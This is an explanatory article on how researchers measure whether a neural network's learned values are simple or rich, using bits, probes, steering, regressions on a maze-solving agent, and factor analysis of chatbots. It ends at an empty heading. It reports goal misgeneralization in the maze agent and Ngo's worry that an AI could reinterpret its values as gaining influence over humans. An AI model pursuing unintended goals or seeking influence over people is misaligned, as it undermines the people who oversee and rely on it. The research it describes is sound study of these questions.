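# Measuring how complex a neural network's learned values are

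## What it means for learned values to be simple or rich

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text how to produce more text. After further training as an assistant, it also recommends one course over another, refuses some requests and answers moral questions. The considerations that steer these choices and judgments, as far as evidence can identify them, are the network's learned values. Nobody programs these values in directly, so researchers have to infer both what they are and how complex they are. Learned values are simple if a short statement captures them, and rich if any accurate statement has to list many considerations whose weight depends on the situation.

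Suppose two models give the same answers to twenty yes-or-no moral questions. One follows a single rule, which is to approve whatever causes the least harm. The other weighs harm against honesty, promises, consent, loyalty and many other considerations, with weights that depend on the circumstances. On these twenty questions, the other considerations happened to support the same answers as minimizing harm. What evidence would distinguish the two models?

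A list of twenty yes-or-no answers takes 20 bits, so no set of values can look more complex than that on this test, however much else it contains. Questions are useful when different considerations favor different answers, and adding more questions on which they agree would not help. One useful question is whether to keep a promise to a dead friend when breaking it would hurt nobody. A rule that considers only harm gives no reason to keep the promise, but a model that gives promises some weight of their own may answer differently.

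Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, writing in *Nature* with a group that includes researchers from Google DeepMind, draw a related distinction between moral performance, which is producing appropriate outputs, and moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They propose varying the features of a case and checking which ones change the answer. UAB Reporter (2026), a university's account of the paper, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which most people condemn but excuse when the lie protects a surprise party. The party is a context-dependent factor, meaning a feature of the situation that changes which consideration prevails or how much weight it gets. The day of the week should not affect the judgment in this way. Models complicate the test because they are brittle, and some have reversed their answers when researchers replaced a multiple-choice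 format with a short open reply. A measure that counted every feature that changed an answer would score such a model's values as rich even though its answers were only erratic.

Most existing tests could not tell the two models apart. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveys 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored verdicts, 66 used fixed sets of cases, and only 23 looked at how a model weighs the relevant features of a case.

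### Counting values in bits

Researchers need to know the length of each statement of a model's values and how well it fits in order to compare a short one with a long one. Fidelity is the share of the model's held-out judgments, meaning those nobody used to devise the statement, that the statement reproduces. If the harm rule matches 930 of a model's answers to 1,000 new questions, its fidelity is 93%. Researchers should compare that figure with a baseline, because if the model answers "no" to 80% of the questions, the rule "always say no" already scores 80%.

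Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in a fixed language. Value complexity is then the amount of information needed to state the considerations and how they combine, at a given accuracy. In symbols, if L(d) is the length of a description d and F(d) its fidelity, the complexity at accuracy *a* is

C(a) = min { L(d) : F(d) ≥ a },

the length of the shortest description that is accurate enough. Demanding more accuracy can raise C but never lower it.

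The purest version of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, written K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. K is tiny for a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, because one line of code prints them, but it is almost certainly close to a million bits for a million coin flips, because nothing much shorter than the list itself will reproduce it. No algorithm can compute K for every x, so researchers use compression programs, which give only an upper limit because a shorter program may exist.

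K also depends on the programming language, but for any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x. The constant matters little for a gigabyte of data, but it can be larger than a moral rule of a few hundred bits. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper on measuring logical complexity, adds that even with this guarantee, the choice of how to encode the objects as strings of digits is arbitrary. For example, a researcher can present a moral question as a paragraph of English or as a row of features ("harm: 3; lie: yes; promise: no"), and whoever prepared the row has already made many of the moral judgments.

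### Three senses of "simple"

People who call a model's values simple may mean that few factors affect its judgments, that it converts everything to one internal scale, or that a short rule can reproduce its judgments. These properties often occur together, but they don't have to, as three hypothetical models illustrate.

| Invented model | Few factors? | One shared scale? | Short rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
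| Never lies; otherwise picks the least harm | Yes, two | No | Yes |
| Turns forty considerations into points on one score, with different points in each of 25 kinds of situation | No, forty | Yes | No, a thousand numbers |
| Looks up harm and benefit, each graded 1 to 10, in an irregular table of verdicts | Yes, two | No | No, 100 bits |

The model that never lies will not lie to prevent any amount of harm, so it has no exchange rate between lies and harm, but its whole policy fits in a sentence. The table model considers only two things, but its hundred verdicts follow no pattern, so the shortest description of them is the table itself. (If they had followed the rule "approve if benefit exceeds harm", those five words would have described all hundred.) The forty-factor model is the easiest to misjudge. A researcher who found its single score and stopped there would call its values simple,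 while one who tried to write the policy down would call them rich, and each would be right in a different sense. The score also puts the options in any one situation in a consistent order, so coherence, meaning freedom from contradiction among preferences, does not show that values are simple either.

Even the number of factors depends on how finely values are grouped. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, examined 308,210 conversations in which Anthropic's Claude models had answered subjective questions. They defined a value as a normative consideration that guides how the model settles on a response, and had another Claude model label the values on display. This produced 3,307 distinct values, which they grouped by similarity into 266 clusters, then 26, then 5. "Autonomy", for example, can be counted as one value or split into patient autonomy, learner autonomy,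 team autonomy and more. Both 5 and 3,307 are therefore valid counts for the same conversations. The labels also describe the values expressed in the model's replies, which may differ from what produced those replies.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can support a claim about a short rule with the network's answers alone, but to test for a shared scale inside the network, they have to look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The activations at a given layer form a long list, h = (h₁, h₂, …). A direction is a fixed weighted combination of them, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …, whose size tracks some property of the input, such as how much harm a text describes.

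Researchers usually find directions with a linear probe. They collect texts with and without the property, record the network's activations on them, and fit the weights w that best predict which texts have the property. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how networks work inside, warns that probes detect correlation, so a probe can predict the property from activations that have no causal link to the network's output. A harm probe, for instance, might be detecting words about injury rather than harm itself.

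Researchers usually test whether a direction has a causal effect by steering. They average the activations over texts with the property, subtract the average over texts without it, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs: h′ = h + αv, where h is the original activation, v is the difference and α sets the strength. If the answers change in the expected way, the direction has at least some causal effect on them. *Line of Sight* (2025) tried to steer an image-captioning model towards describing a different class of object from the one in the picture. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and steering along them changed what the model did.

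A probe can succeed where steering fails, because a direction can carry information about a variable without governing the choices downstream. *Representation Without Control* (2026) stresses this point and treats readout and steering together as a stronger test than either alone. Even when steering works, the network may not ordinarily rely on the direction researchers steered along. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats steering as the problem of recovering a hidden variable, which classical results show is impossible without assumptions about the structure that produced the data.

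Behaviour and machinery should also be kept apart because networks that behave identically can work differently inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of small networks that take the coordinates of a pixel and return its colour. One network in each pair had evolved through an open-ended search on a website called Picbreeder. The other came from ordinary training, which adjusts a network's weights step by step towards a fixed target. In one pair, both networks draw the same skull, so they agree on every possible input. Inside, the evolved network computes each regularity roughly once and keeps independent features separate, while the trained network splits single concepts into redundant pieces and tangles them with others. Kumar and colleagues compare the tangled kind to spaghetti code and suspect that large models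 resemble it, though they demonstrated this only with toy images. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that the tidy kind is rare among the internal arrangements that solve a given problem. If that holds for language models, a network could judge by a short rule and still contain a dozen scattered copies of it. Its values would then be simple in behaviour but hard to find with any single probe.

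### Why anyone wants to know

Developers have a practical reason to measure whether a model's values are simple or rich. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out what Anthropic intends for its models, contrasts guiding a model by clear rules with cultivating judgment that it applies in context. It mostly favours judgment, but acknowledges that a model that uses judgment is less predictable and harder to evaluate than one that follows rules. Training does not always produce what the developer intends. A model trained to use judgment might instead learn a short rule that happens to imitate judgment on the training cases, and only a measurement of the finished model would reveal this.

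Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an older, theoretical reason in *Complexity of value*. He argues that an AI that had to do right without consulting people any further would need preferences with high Kolmogorov complexity. He starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure, and argues that these do not reduce to one another. For example, a weak AI that maximized happiness might give people a little more freedom because it makes them happier, but a powerful one would look for whatever produces the most happiness, and might settle on a vast number of brains held at maximum pleasure, without any freedom.

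The thesis makes three claims. Good values consist of many independent facts, no short principle generates those facts, and leaving out a few of them can ruin the result. To illustrate the third, Yudkowsky imagines a 1,000-byte specification of a worthwhile life that loses all its value when 50 bytes are removed, because those bytes required somebody conscious to be living the life. He supports the second with a counting argument. There are 2⁸⁰ times as many 1,000-byte strings as 990-byte strings, and each short string can stand for only one long one, so hardly any long string compresses by even ten bytes. The count is correct, but it is evidence against a short principle only if human values resemble a randomly chosen string, and evolution and culture may well have given them more pattern than that. Yudkowsky grants that there is no central proof, and he also cites failed attempts to reduce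 value to a simple principle, such as Jeremy Bentham's attempt to derive all value from pleasure.

Yudkowsky's thesis is about what good values would need to contain, not what networks in fact learn. If he is right, a network whose values fit on one line has the wrong values, unless the line amounts to asking people what they want. Finding that a network has rich values would not show that they are good, because bad values, such as a collection of petty grudges, can also take ten thousand bits to describe.

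In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes how agents, possibly including neural networks, come to represent their earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. His clearest human example is utilitarianism, which starts from ordinary moral intuitions and ends with one concern, total welfare, that absorbs or overrides the rest. The pressure towards simplicity competes with what Ngo calls conservatism, the preservation of the values and goals the agent already has. He worries that an AI that had learned to value emotional connection with people and the appearance of trustworthiness might come to treat both as special cases of gaining influence over humans. Systematization can also go well, as when kindness and cooperation merge into benevolence. He does not expect it to go to the extreme, because large networks have spare capacity and may need simplicity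 less than human brains do.

A commenter on the essay objects that an agent has no reason to replace its values with simpler ones. If it cares about X, Y and Z, and a simpler value W would generate all three, it might use W as a shortcut in planning while still caring about X, Y and Z rather than W. Ngo replies that the old values are underdefined because they include no procedure for settling conflicts between rules, and that a capable mind will notice and repair this gap. The commenter answers that people torn between two rules do eventually pick one, so some weighting must already exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, also a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, describes a similar worry about human ethics. Philosophers fit principles to intuitions much as statisticians fit curves to data, trading simplicity against fit. But a person who does whatever seems right in each case fits their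 intuitions perfectly without any principles, and if there is no moral truth for principles to approximate, it is unclear what is wrong with that. Carlsmith raises the challenge in order to answer it, and thinks systematic ethics is worth defending.

Ngo's reply explains why an agent would want to settle conflicts between its values, but not why settling them should make the values simpler. Another commenter points out that an agent can resolve a conflict by adding a special case ("in this situation, rule X beats rule Y"), and that chess players improve this way, with their rules becoming more detailed and gaining more exceptions. On this account, values grow richer with training. The disagreement is partly empirical, since the shortest accurate description of a model's values should shrink during training if the values are systematized and grow if they accumulate special cases.

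### What a measure must fix in advance

To test either prediction, researchers have to choose a set of situations, a required level of accuracy and a language for measuring description length, and each choice can change the result.

The harm rule had perfect fidelity on the original twenty questions but would lose it if someone added cases about promises. Sampling cases from ordinary use does not solve this problem, because three quarters of the values that Huang and colleagues catalogued appeared in fewer than one conversation in 2,500. A test built from a thousand typical conversations would miss most of those values. The rare cases may be the ones that matter, if they are where a model's considerations conflict.

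Which of two models has simpler values can depend on how accurately the researcher wants to describe their judgments. Suppose one model's judgments take 10 bits to describe at 90% accuracy and 5,000 bits at 99%, because a crude rule covers most cases and the rest follow no clear pattern. Suppose another model's take 200 bits at 90% and 300 at 99%. The first model's values are simpler at 90% but more complex at 99%, so a careful study would report the whole curve C(a) instead of one point on it.

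The choice of description language makes the largest difference to how complex a value appears. "Act as a conscientious doctor would" is only six words for a reader who knows about doctors, but it would take an enormous program to express in a language with no concept of a patient. Ngo makes the same point about agents, arguing that a value is simple or complex relative to the concepts an agent already uses to predict the world. This is a reason to measure program length given a trained model, which supplies such concepts so that the program doesn't have to define them. Researchers have to choose the language before they see the model's verdicts. Otherwise, they could coin a word for the entire pattern of verdicts and report a description length of one word.

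## Counting what sways a maze-solving agent

Mazes are a good place to try counting the considerations behind a network's behaviour, because researchers can measure everything in a maze that might affect a choice. The AI researcher Alex Turner and several colleagues tried this in 2023 with a network that moves a mouse towards a piece of cheese. The network is tiny by current standards, but the team went beyond listing guesses about what affects its choices and also examined its internal activations.

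Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained the network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to reward. The network has 3.5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It receives an image of the whole maze and chooses whether the mouse moves up, down, left or right or stays put. In every training maze the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, and by the end of training the mouse reached it almost every time. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead. This is goal misgeneralization, in which a network stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended.

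### Shards or a single utility function

The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applies shard theory to the mouse. According to this theory, several influences, called shards, shape a trained network's decisions, and each is stronger in situations like those in which it earned reward. The mouse would have a cheese shard and a corner shard. In training, the cheese was always near the corner and usually near the mouse when the mouse had to choose a path. The cheese shard should therefore determine the mouse's path more often when the cheese is near the mouse or near the corner.

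The rival description gives the mouse one utility function, a fixed rule that assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose the cheese is worth V_c, the corner is worth V_k, and every step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A mouse d_c steps from the cheese and d_k steps from the corner goes for the cheese when

V_c · γ^(d_c) > V_k · γ^(d_k).

If the cheese is worth 10, the corner 8 and γ is 0.9, then cheese six steps away has a present value of about 5.3 and a corner three steps away has one of about 5.8, so the mouse goes to the corner. Only the ratio of V_c to V_k matters, so that ratio and γ describe the whole policy. Context also affects this mouse's choice, but only through the number of steps to each goal, which varies from maze to maze.

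### The regressions

Grietzer and Turner (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. In the other mazes, the cheese mostly lay on the way to the corner, so the mouse's route didn't show which one it prioritized. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes they kept, which is the baseline for any prediction of its choice.

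After watching videos of the mouse, Grietzer and Turner had the impression that closeness mattered, and they turned it into eleven candidate features. Ten were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right block), measured either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the grid. For each feature, they fitted a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, on 80% of the mazes and tested it on the remaining 20%. Six of the eleven features beat the baseline, and the best reached 77.5% accuracy on its own. The five that didn't beat it scored between 70.8% and 71.3%.

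With all six successful features in one regression, accuracy rose to 84.1%. Three of them kept the same sign whether Grietzer and Turner used them alone or together:

- corner distance (C), the straight line from the cheese to the top-right square;
- walking distance (W), the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- direct distance (D), the straight line from the decision square to the cheese.

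These three alone reached 82.4%. If p is the probability that the mouse gets the cheese, the fitted formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.355 − 1.405C − 0.577W − 0.516D.

The published tables give no units, but the distances cannot be in maze squares. If they were, cheese ten squares from the corner would contribute −14 to the sum, and the mouse would reach it about three times in a million. The coefficients make sense if C, W and D are measured in standard deviations from the average maze. A rough calculation supports this. If the distances follow bell curves with roughly the published correlations, the formula predicts that the mouse reaches the cheese in about 71% of mazes, as observed.

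When all three distances are average, C, W and D are zero, and the formula gives a 79% chance that the agent goes to the cheese. If the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner and the other two distances stay the same, the sum falls to 1.355 − 1.405 = −0.05. That gives a 49% chance, just low enough to switch the prediction from cheese to corner. If the cheese is instead one standard deviation nearer the corner than average, the chance is 94%.

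| Features in the regression | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always "cheese") | 71.4% |
| Corner distance | 77.3% |
| Walking and direct distance | 75.9% |
| Corner and walking distance | 81.7% |
| Corner and direct distance | 81.9% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| All six that beat the baseline alone | 84.1% |

This is a crude version of the curve C(a), with the number of features standing in for bits. At 82% fidelity, three distances and four numbers are enough to describe the mouse's values. Context clearly sways the mouse, but that alone does not make its values complex.

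The description also fails to remove more than half of the baseline's errors. Some of these are probably unavoidable, because the mouse picks each move at random according to the network's output probabilities and can behave differently in two runs of the same maze. The team ran each maze only once, but repeated runs would have shown how accurate any description could be. Other errors may come from the shape of the formula. When the team plotted the cheese's position against the mouse's success, they found a clear but nonlinear relationship, so fitting a better curve to the same three distances might help as much as adding features.

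### Why three might be two, or four

A month before Turner and colleagues settled on three factors, their first regression had identified four, which together gave 83.3% accuracy on a sample with a 69.1% baseline. The fourth was the decision square's straight-line distance from the top-right block. Its coefficient was positive, so the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team had expected the opposite. A reader, Dan Braun, warned them that when features are correlated, even the sign of a coefficient can be misleading.

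This problem is called collinearity. If every maze with a long walk to the cheese also had the cheese far away in a straight line, no amount of data could show which distance the mouse responded to. In the actual mazes, walking distance and straight-line distance are strongly but not perfectly correlated, at 0.886. The table shows that dropping either one lowers accuracy by less than a percentage point, because the other stands in for it, while dropping both lowers it by five. The evidence that distance to the cheese matters is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the two kinds of distance matter separately.

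The weights are unstable for the same reason. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the paper that followed the blog posts, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) refitted the formula to the same network using only about 550 mazes. The coefficient for walking distance went from −0.577 to −0.348, and the one for direct distance went from −0.516 to −0.745, so direct distance became the larger of the two in magnitude. They caution against relying on the size of the coefficients and base their argument on the signs.

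Signs can flip too. The number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square has a negative coefficient when it is the only feature, as one would expect if closeness to the corner favours the cheese. In the regression with six features, its coefficient is +1.142, while that of corner distance swells to −2.522. The features overlap so much that the regression exaggerates one and uses another to correct the excess. Grietzer and Turner treated such flips as a sign of an artefact and kept only the features that did not flip. (For direct distance in the six-feature regression, the paper prints +0.523 where the post has −0.523. The paper also states that this sign never flipped, so the plus is presumably a misprint.)

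The rule is sensible, but Grietzer and Turner acknowledge that it isn't rigorous, and it may discard real influences. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner to the three chosen features raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, as high as with all six. The team left this feature out partly because they couldn't think of a mechanism for its flipped sign. Yet a commenter on the original post offered a mechanism for the discarded fourth factor. When the mouse is far from the corner, the cheese should be relatively more attractive, as the discounting formula also implies. The final count therefore depended partly on which effects the researchers could explain.

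Of the three factors Mini and colleagues kept, direct distance has the weakest support. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping it did not reduce accuracy. They also fitted the formula to thirteen of Langosco's networks, including the original, each trained with the cheese in a top-right block of a different size. Corner distance and walking distance had negative coefficients in all thirteen. The coefficient for direct distance was exactly zero in three and positive in one.

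Editing mazes by hand gave better evidence than the regressions because the team could change one distance at a time. When they rearranged walls to lengthen the walk to the cheese without changing any straight-line distance, the mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese. Edits that changed only the direct distance were harder to construct and gave mixed results, so that factor is doubtful, while the other two seem secure.

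### What straight-line distance would settle

The third factor matters because the simple utility function does not include it. Two neighbouring squares may be twenty steps apart if a wall separates them, and only the twenty steps should matter to a mouse that discounts future rewards. If cheese just behind a wall attracts the mouse more than cheese the same number of steps away on the far side of the maze, something other than discounting is influencing it. Mini and colleagues describe the network's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated".

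Corner distance is also a problem for the simple function. Turner and colleagues show one maze in which the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't detour two squares for cheese farther from the corner. A mouse with fixed values for cheese and corner should, if anything, do the reverse, because it would discount a distant corner more heavily.

Grietzer and Turner suggested a more sophisticated utility function that might account for the mouse's behavior. Suppose the mouse gains some value every turn, more the closer it is to the top right, and a fixed bonus for sharing a square with the cheese. It also discounts the future and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. Cheese near the corner would then be attractive because the mouse would expect to collect it and keep gaining value near the corner, though a long walk would still make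 the cheese less attractive. They did not fit such a function and doubted that it would predict the mouse well, but said it deserved a fair trial.

This function accounts for corner distance and walking distance, the two secure factors. It does not account for direct distance, which would be the best evidence against it, but that factor disappeared in the second batch. The regression alone does not favour shards either, because its weighted sum puts all three distances on one scale, as a utility function does. To decide between the descriptions, someone would have to write both out in full and compare their lengths at the same accuracy. Grietzer and Turner argue for shards partly on grounds of length. They suspect that a utility function that matched the mouse would look gerrymandered and that a description in terms of shards would be more compact, but they did not measure either length.

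A commenter on the statistics thought the network was too weak to be informative. They predicted that a single goal would describe agents better as the agents became more capable, much as Ngo expects values to be systematized. They offered to bet at even odds that a stronger learning algorithm, DreamerV3, would produce an agent that found the cheese in over 90% of test mazes. Turner said that would somewhat surprise him. He replied that a network with a quarter as many channels had also learned to reach the cheese every time in training, so the original had more capacity than it needed. He added that even a network trained with the cheese anywhere in a fifteen-by-fifteen block still sometimes went to the corner. His reply answers the objection that this network was too small for its task, but not the prediction about more capable agents.

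### Eleven channels for one piece of cheese

The team also looked for activations inside the network that track the cheese's position. About halfway through, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. They moved the cheese around and found eleven channels whose high values followed it.

Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels affected behaviour by replacing the channels' activations with values recorded in a different maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, the swap should redirect the mouse when the other maze has the cheese elsewhere and change nothing when the cheese is in the same place. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice, mainly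 through the cheese's location, but the 11% suggests they also carry some other information.

A broader measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's moves by 1.26% when the cheese was elsewhere and by 0.88% when it was in the same place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%. Turner had expected a larger contrast. The average may hide large changes at a few important squares, which were the ones used in the first test.

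Changing just one of 32,768 activations was often enough to draw the mouse towards a chosen spot, though this worked less well for spots far from the route to the corner. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team did not find.

The eleven channels are mostly redundant copies of one piece of information, like the duplicated features that Kumar and colleagues found in their image networks, so they should not be counted as eleven considerations. A commenter on the original post asked why the team regarded the channels as part of the mouse's motivation, when they might only encode its belief about where the cheese is. One of the team replied that different channels seem to start computations that favour the cheese under slightly different conditions. But another of the team's experiments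 fits the commenter's reading. When they subtracted the difference between activations with and without cheese, the mouse often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference did not make the mouse seek the cheese more strongly.

The experiments confirm that the cheese's location guides the mouse, but they do not confirm the count. Mini and colleagues did not find a channel for corner distance or direct distance, or the place where the network weighs one goal against the other.

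*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined layers nearer the output of the same network and found channels that each push the mouse in one direction. One of them, channel 121, is high when the mouse should go up to reach the cheese, at least in mazes like those used in training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often tracks the path to the corner instead, and the mouse still goes up. Setting the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. Other channels push right, left or down, and the post hypothesizes that the last layers add up these pushes. This resembles shard theory's picture of many small influences, but these influences favour directions rather than goals, and counting them would give yet another number for the same mouse.

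### Later agents

Trim and Grayston (2024), who also studied the internals of a network trained on mazes, found that it tended to move towards the top right even when the maze had no goal. This fits the idea that the corner attracts the mouse independently of the cheese.

A much larger study came out on the side of a single scale. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents learned one target and then another. Brown and Young then placed pairs of objects in new mazes, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and ran each agent 100 times per pair. They gave every object one score, s, and modelled the probability of choosing A over B as

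P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

With scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs, this formula correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the rest. Twenty-four numbers therefore summarize 276 preferences fairly well, even though nothing in the training required the preferences to be consistent. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents often kept a liking for the first target's features after training on the second. Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history using only a few internal variables.

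This does not contradict the cheese study, because the two studies tested different things. Brown and Young averaged each preference over 100 mazes, so the effects of distance largely cancel out. An agent could switch between a cross and a ring depending on which was closer and still look, on average, like an agent with one fixed score for each. Grietzer and Turner kept the two goals fixed and varied the distances, so they could find only factors related to distance. If either group had used the other's test, it might well have reached a different view of how simple its agents' values were.

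In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B in a similar world. They described small grids to it in text and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Some grids contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards it. When two routes were equally short and one passed the key, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. Nobody had trained it to collect keys for this task. A regression on distances to the goal would have missed the keys' effect, which Arghal and colleagues found only because they had thought to put a useless key in the grid.

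Their study also shows why a language model's choices are harder to interpret than the mouse's. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, so a wrong turn could reflect confusion as easily as a competing goal.

### What the method would need for a chatbot

Running a language model on thousands of cases is easy, but preparing those cases for a regression like Grietzer and Turner's is much harder. A computer can calculate every distance in a maze exactly, whereas rating the features of a moral dilemma requires moral judgment, and errors in the ratings make those features' effects look smaller.

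Collinearity would probably also be worse. In ordinary cases, lies tend to come with broken promises and harm with lack of consent, just as long paths through a maze tend to come with long straight-line distances. Researchers can write cases that separate these considerations, such as a harmless lie that breaks no promise, but such cases may be unlike the model's usual inputs. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of considerations. If the weight of each consideration depends on the others, forty considerations have 780 pairs to test, not counting combinations of three or more.

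The regression's main limitation is that it can only find features listed in advance, whereas some other statistical methods look for factors in a model's answers without a list. Grietzer and Turner could get a list by watching videos of a mouse with two obvious places to go. Suppose a chatbot is more lenient when a case describes the wrongdoer sympathetically, but nobody has listed sympathy as a feature. If the cases with sympathetic descriptions also tend to involve less harm, the regression will attribute both effects to harm. The count would then be wrong even if all the signs were stable and the accuracy was high. Changing only the description of the wrongdoer would expose the error, much as moving a wall did for the mouse, but somebody would first have to suspect that sympathy mattered.

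## Counting value dimensions in chatbots' answers

Factor analysis and principal component analysis are ways to look for the considerations behind a set of answers without starting from a list of candidates. If models that rate one harmful act harshly also tend to rate others harshly, their answers to those questions will correlate, and a single factor may account for them. Psychologists have long used both methods to reduce questionnaire answers to a few traits, and researchers now apply them to chatbots.

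Both methods need many respondents, because a model that answers a questionnaire once produces only one row of numbers, which is not enough to calculate a correlation. Researchers therefore put the same questions to many models, or to the same model under many prompts. The dimensions they find describe how these respondents differ from one another, and may not be the considerations that guide any one of them.

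### How the count works

Suppose several hundred models rate how wrong six actions are. Three of the actions cause harm and three are lies. Across the models, ratings of any two harmful actions correlate at 0.8, and so do ratings of any two lies, but ratings of harmful actions do not correlate with ratings of lies. A researcher rescales the ratings of each action to have a variance of 1, so the total variance is 6.

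Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the six ratings that varies most from model to model, where the squares of the weights must add up to 1. It then finds the sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and continues until it has six. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the ratings of the harmful actions, then

- (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/√3 has a variance of (3 + 6 × 0.8)/3 = 2.6;
- (x₁ − x₂)/√2 has a variance of (2 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2.

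Each block of three questions contributes one variance of 2.6 and two of 0.2, so the six variances, called eigenvalues, are 2.6, 2.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The first two make up 5.2 of the total of 6, so two dimensions hold 87% of the variance. On a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues in descending order, the line drops sharply after the second and then runs flat. Researchers look for this bend, or elbow, to decide how many dimensions to keep.

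The models here clearly differ along two dimensions, but there is more than one way to interpret them. Because the two large eigenvalues are equal, "strict about harm" and "strict about lies" describe the differences between the models as well as "strict about everything" and "stricter about harm than about lies" do. Researchers usually choose the pair that is easiest to name.

Factor analysis adds the hypothesis that the correlations come from a few hidden factors. It treats each answer as a weighted sum of these factors plus an error specific to that question. The weights are called loadings. In the example, every question has a loading of 0.894 on its own factor, because 0.894 × 0.894 gives the correlation of 0.8. The factors account for 80% of the variance, compared with 87% for principal components, because principal components also capture some of the variation specific to single questions.

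### Five factors from 123 value words

Psycho-lexical studies assume that people have coined words for all the values that matter to them. Researchers collect these words from dictionaries, ask people to rate themselves on each one and look for factors in the ratings. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, using language models for most of the work.

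Ye and colleagues started from four collections of model output, in which language models had attached 127,407 value labels, 1,183 of them distinct. Removing near-synonyms left 123 value words. For each word, a language model wrote a question asking for advice on a dilemma involving that value. The researchers put all 123 questions to 33 models, each under 21 instructions. They treated each pairing of model and instruction as a "subject", which gave 693 subjects and about 85,000 replies. Another model then scored each subject on every value.

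The scree plot of the results bends at the fifth or sixth component. Ye and colleagues kept five and named them social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Equity, empathy and teamwork have the highest loadings on social responsibility. Boldness has a high positive loading on risk-taking, and stability has a negative one.

The five factors leave out a good deal. Ye and colleagues dropped about thirty of the 123 words to get clear factors, and some of the remaining words fit loosely. Honesty, for example, has a loading of 0.503 on social responsibility. The square of a loading is roughly the share of a word's variation that the factor explains, which is only about a quarter for honesty. On held-out data, the five factors had a comparative fit index of 0.68, where 1 is a perfect fit. That is better than the 0.23 for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten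 basic human values, but psychologists usually look for at least 0.90.

The 21 instructions pose a bigger problem. One was "You are a helpful assistant", but in the other twenty the researchers told the model to desire something specific, such as being ambitious and successful. Nineteen of those desires came from a longer version of Schwartz's list. The researchers had therefore prescribed a value for 660 of the 693 subjects before measuring any. Much of the variation they analysed may come from these instructions, and some of the factors resemble them. Risk-taking correlates at −0.78 with Schwartz's value of security, and self-competence at 0.66 with achievement. Rationality is the exception, since none of the instructions prescribed it and it correlates only weakly with most of Schwartz's values.

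A different list of personas might have produced different factors, or a number other than five. Using only the neutral instruction would avoid this problem but leave 33 subjects, too few to find a reliable structure in 123 words. Ye and colleagues did check whether the scores were reproducible, using the neutral instruction and two very different sets of questions. A model's two value profiles correlated at 0.87 on average, although the correlation was only 0.19 for one early Mistral model. This supports the scores, but it does not test whether different personas would change the number of factors.

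### Ten dimensions chosen in advance

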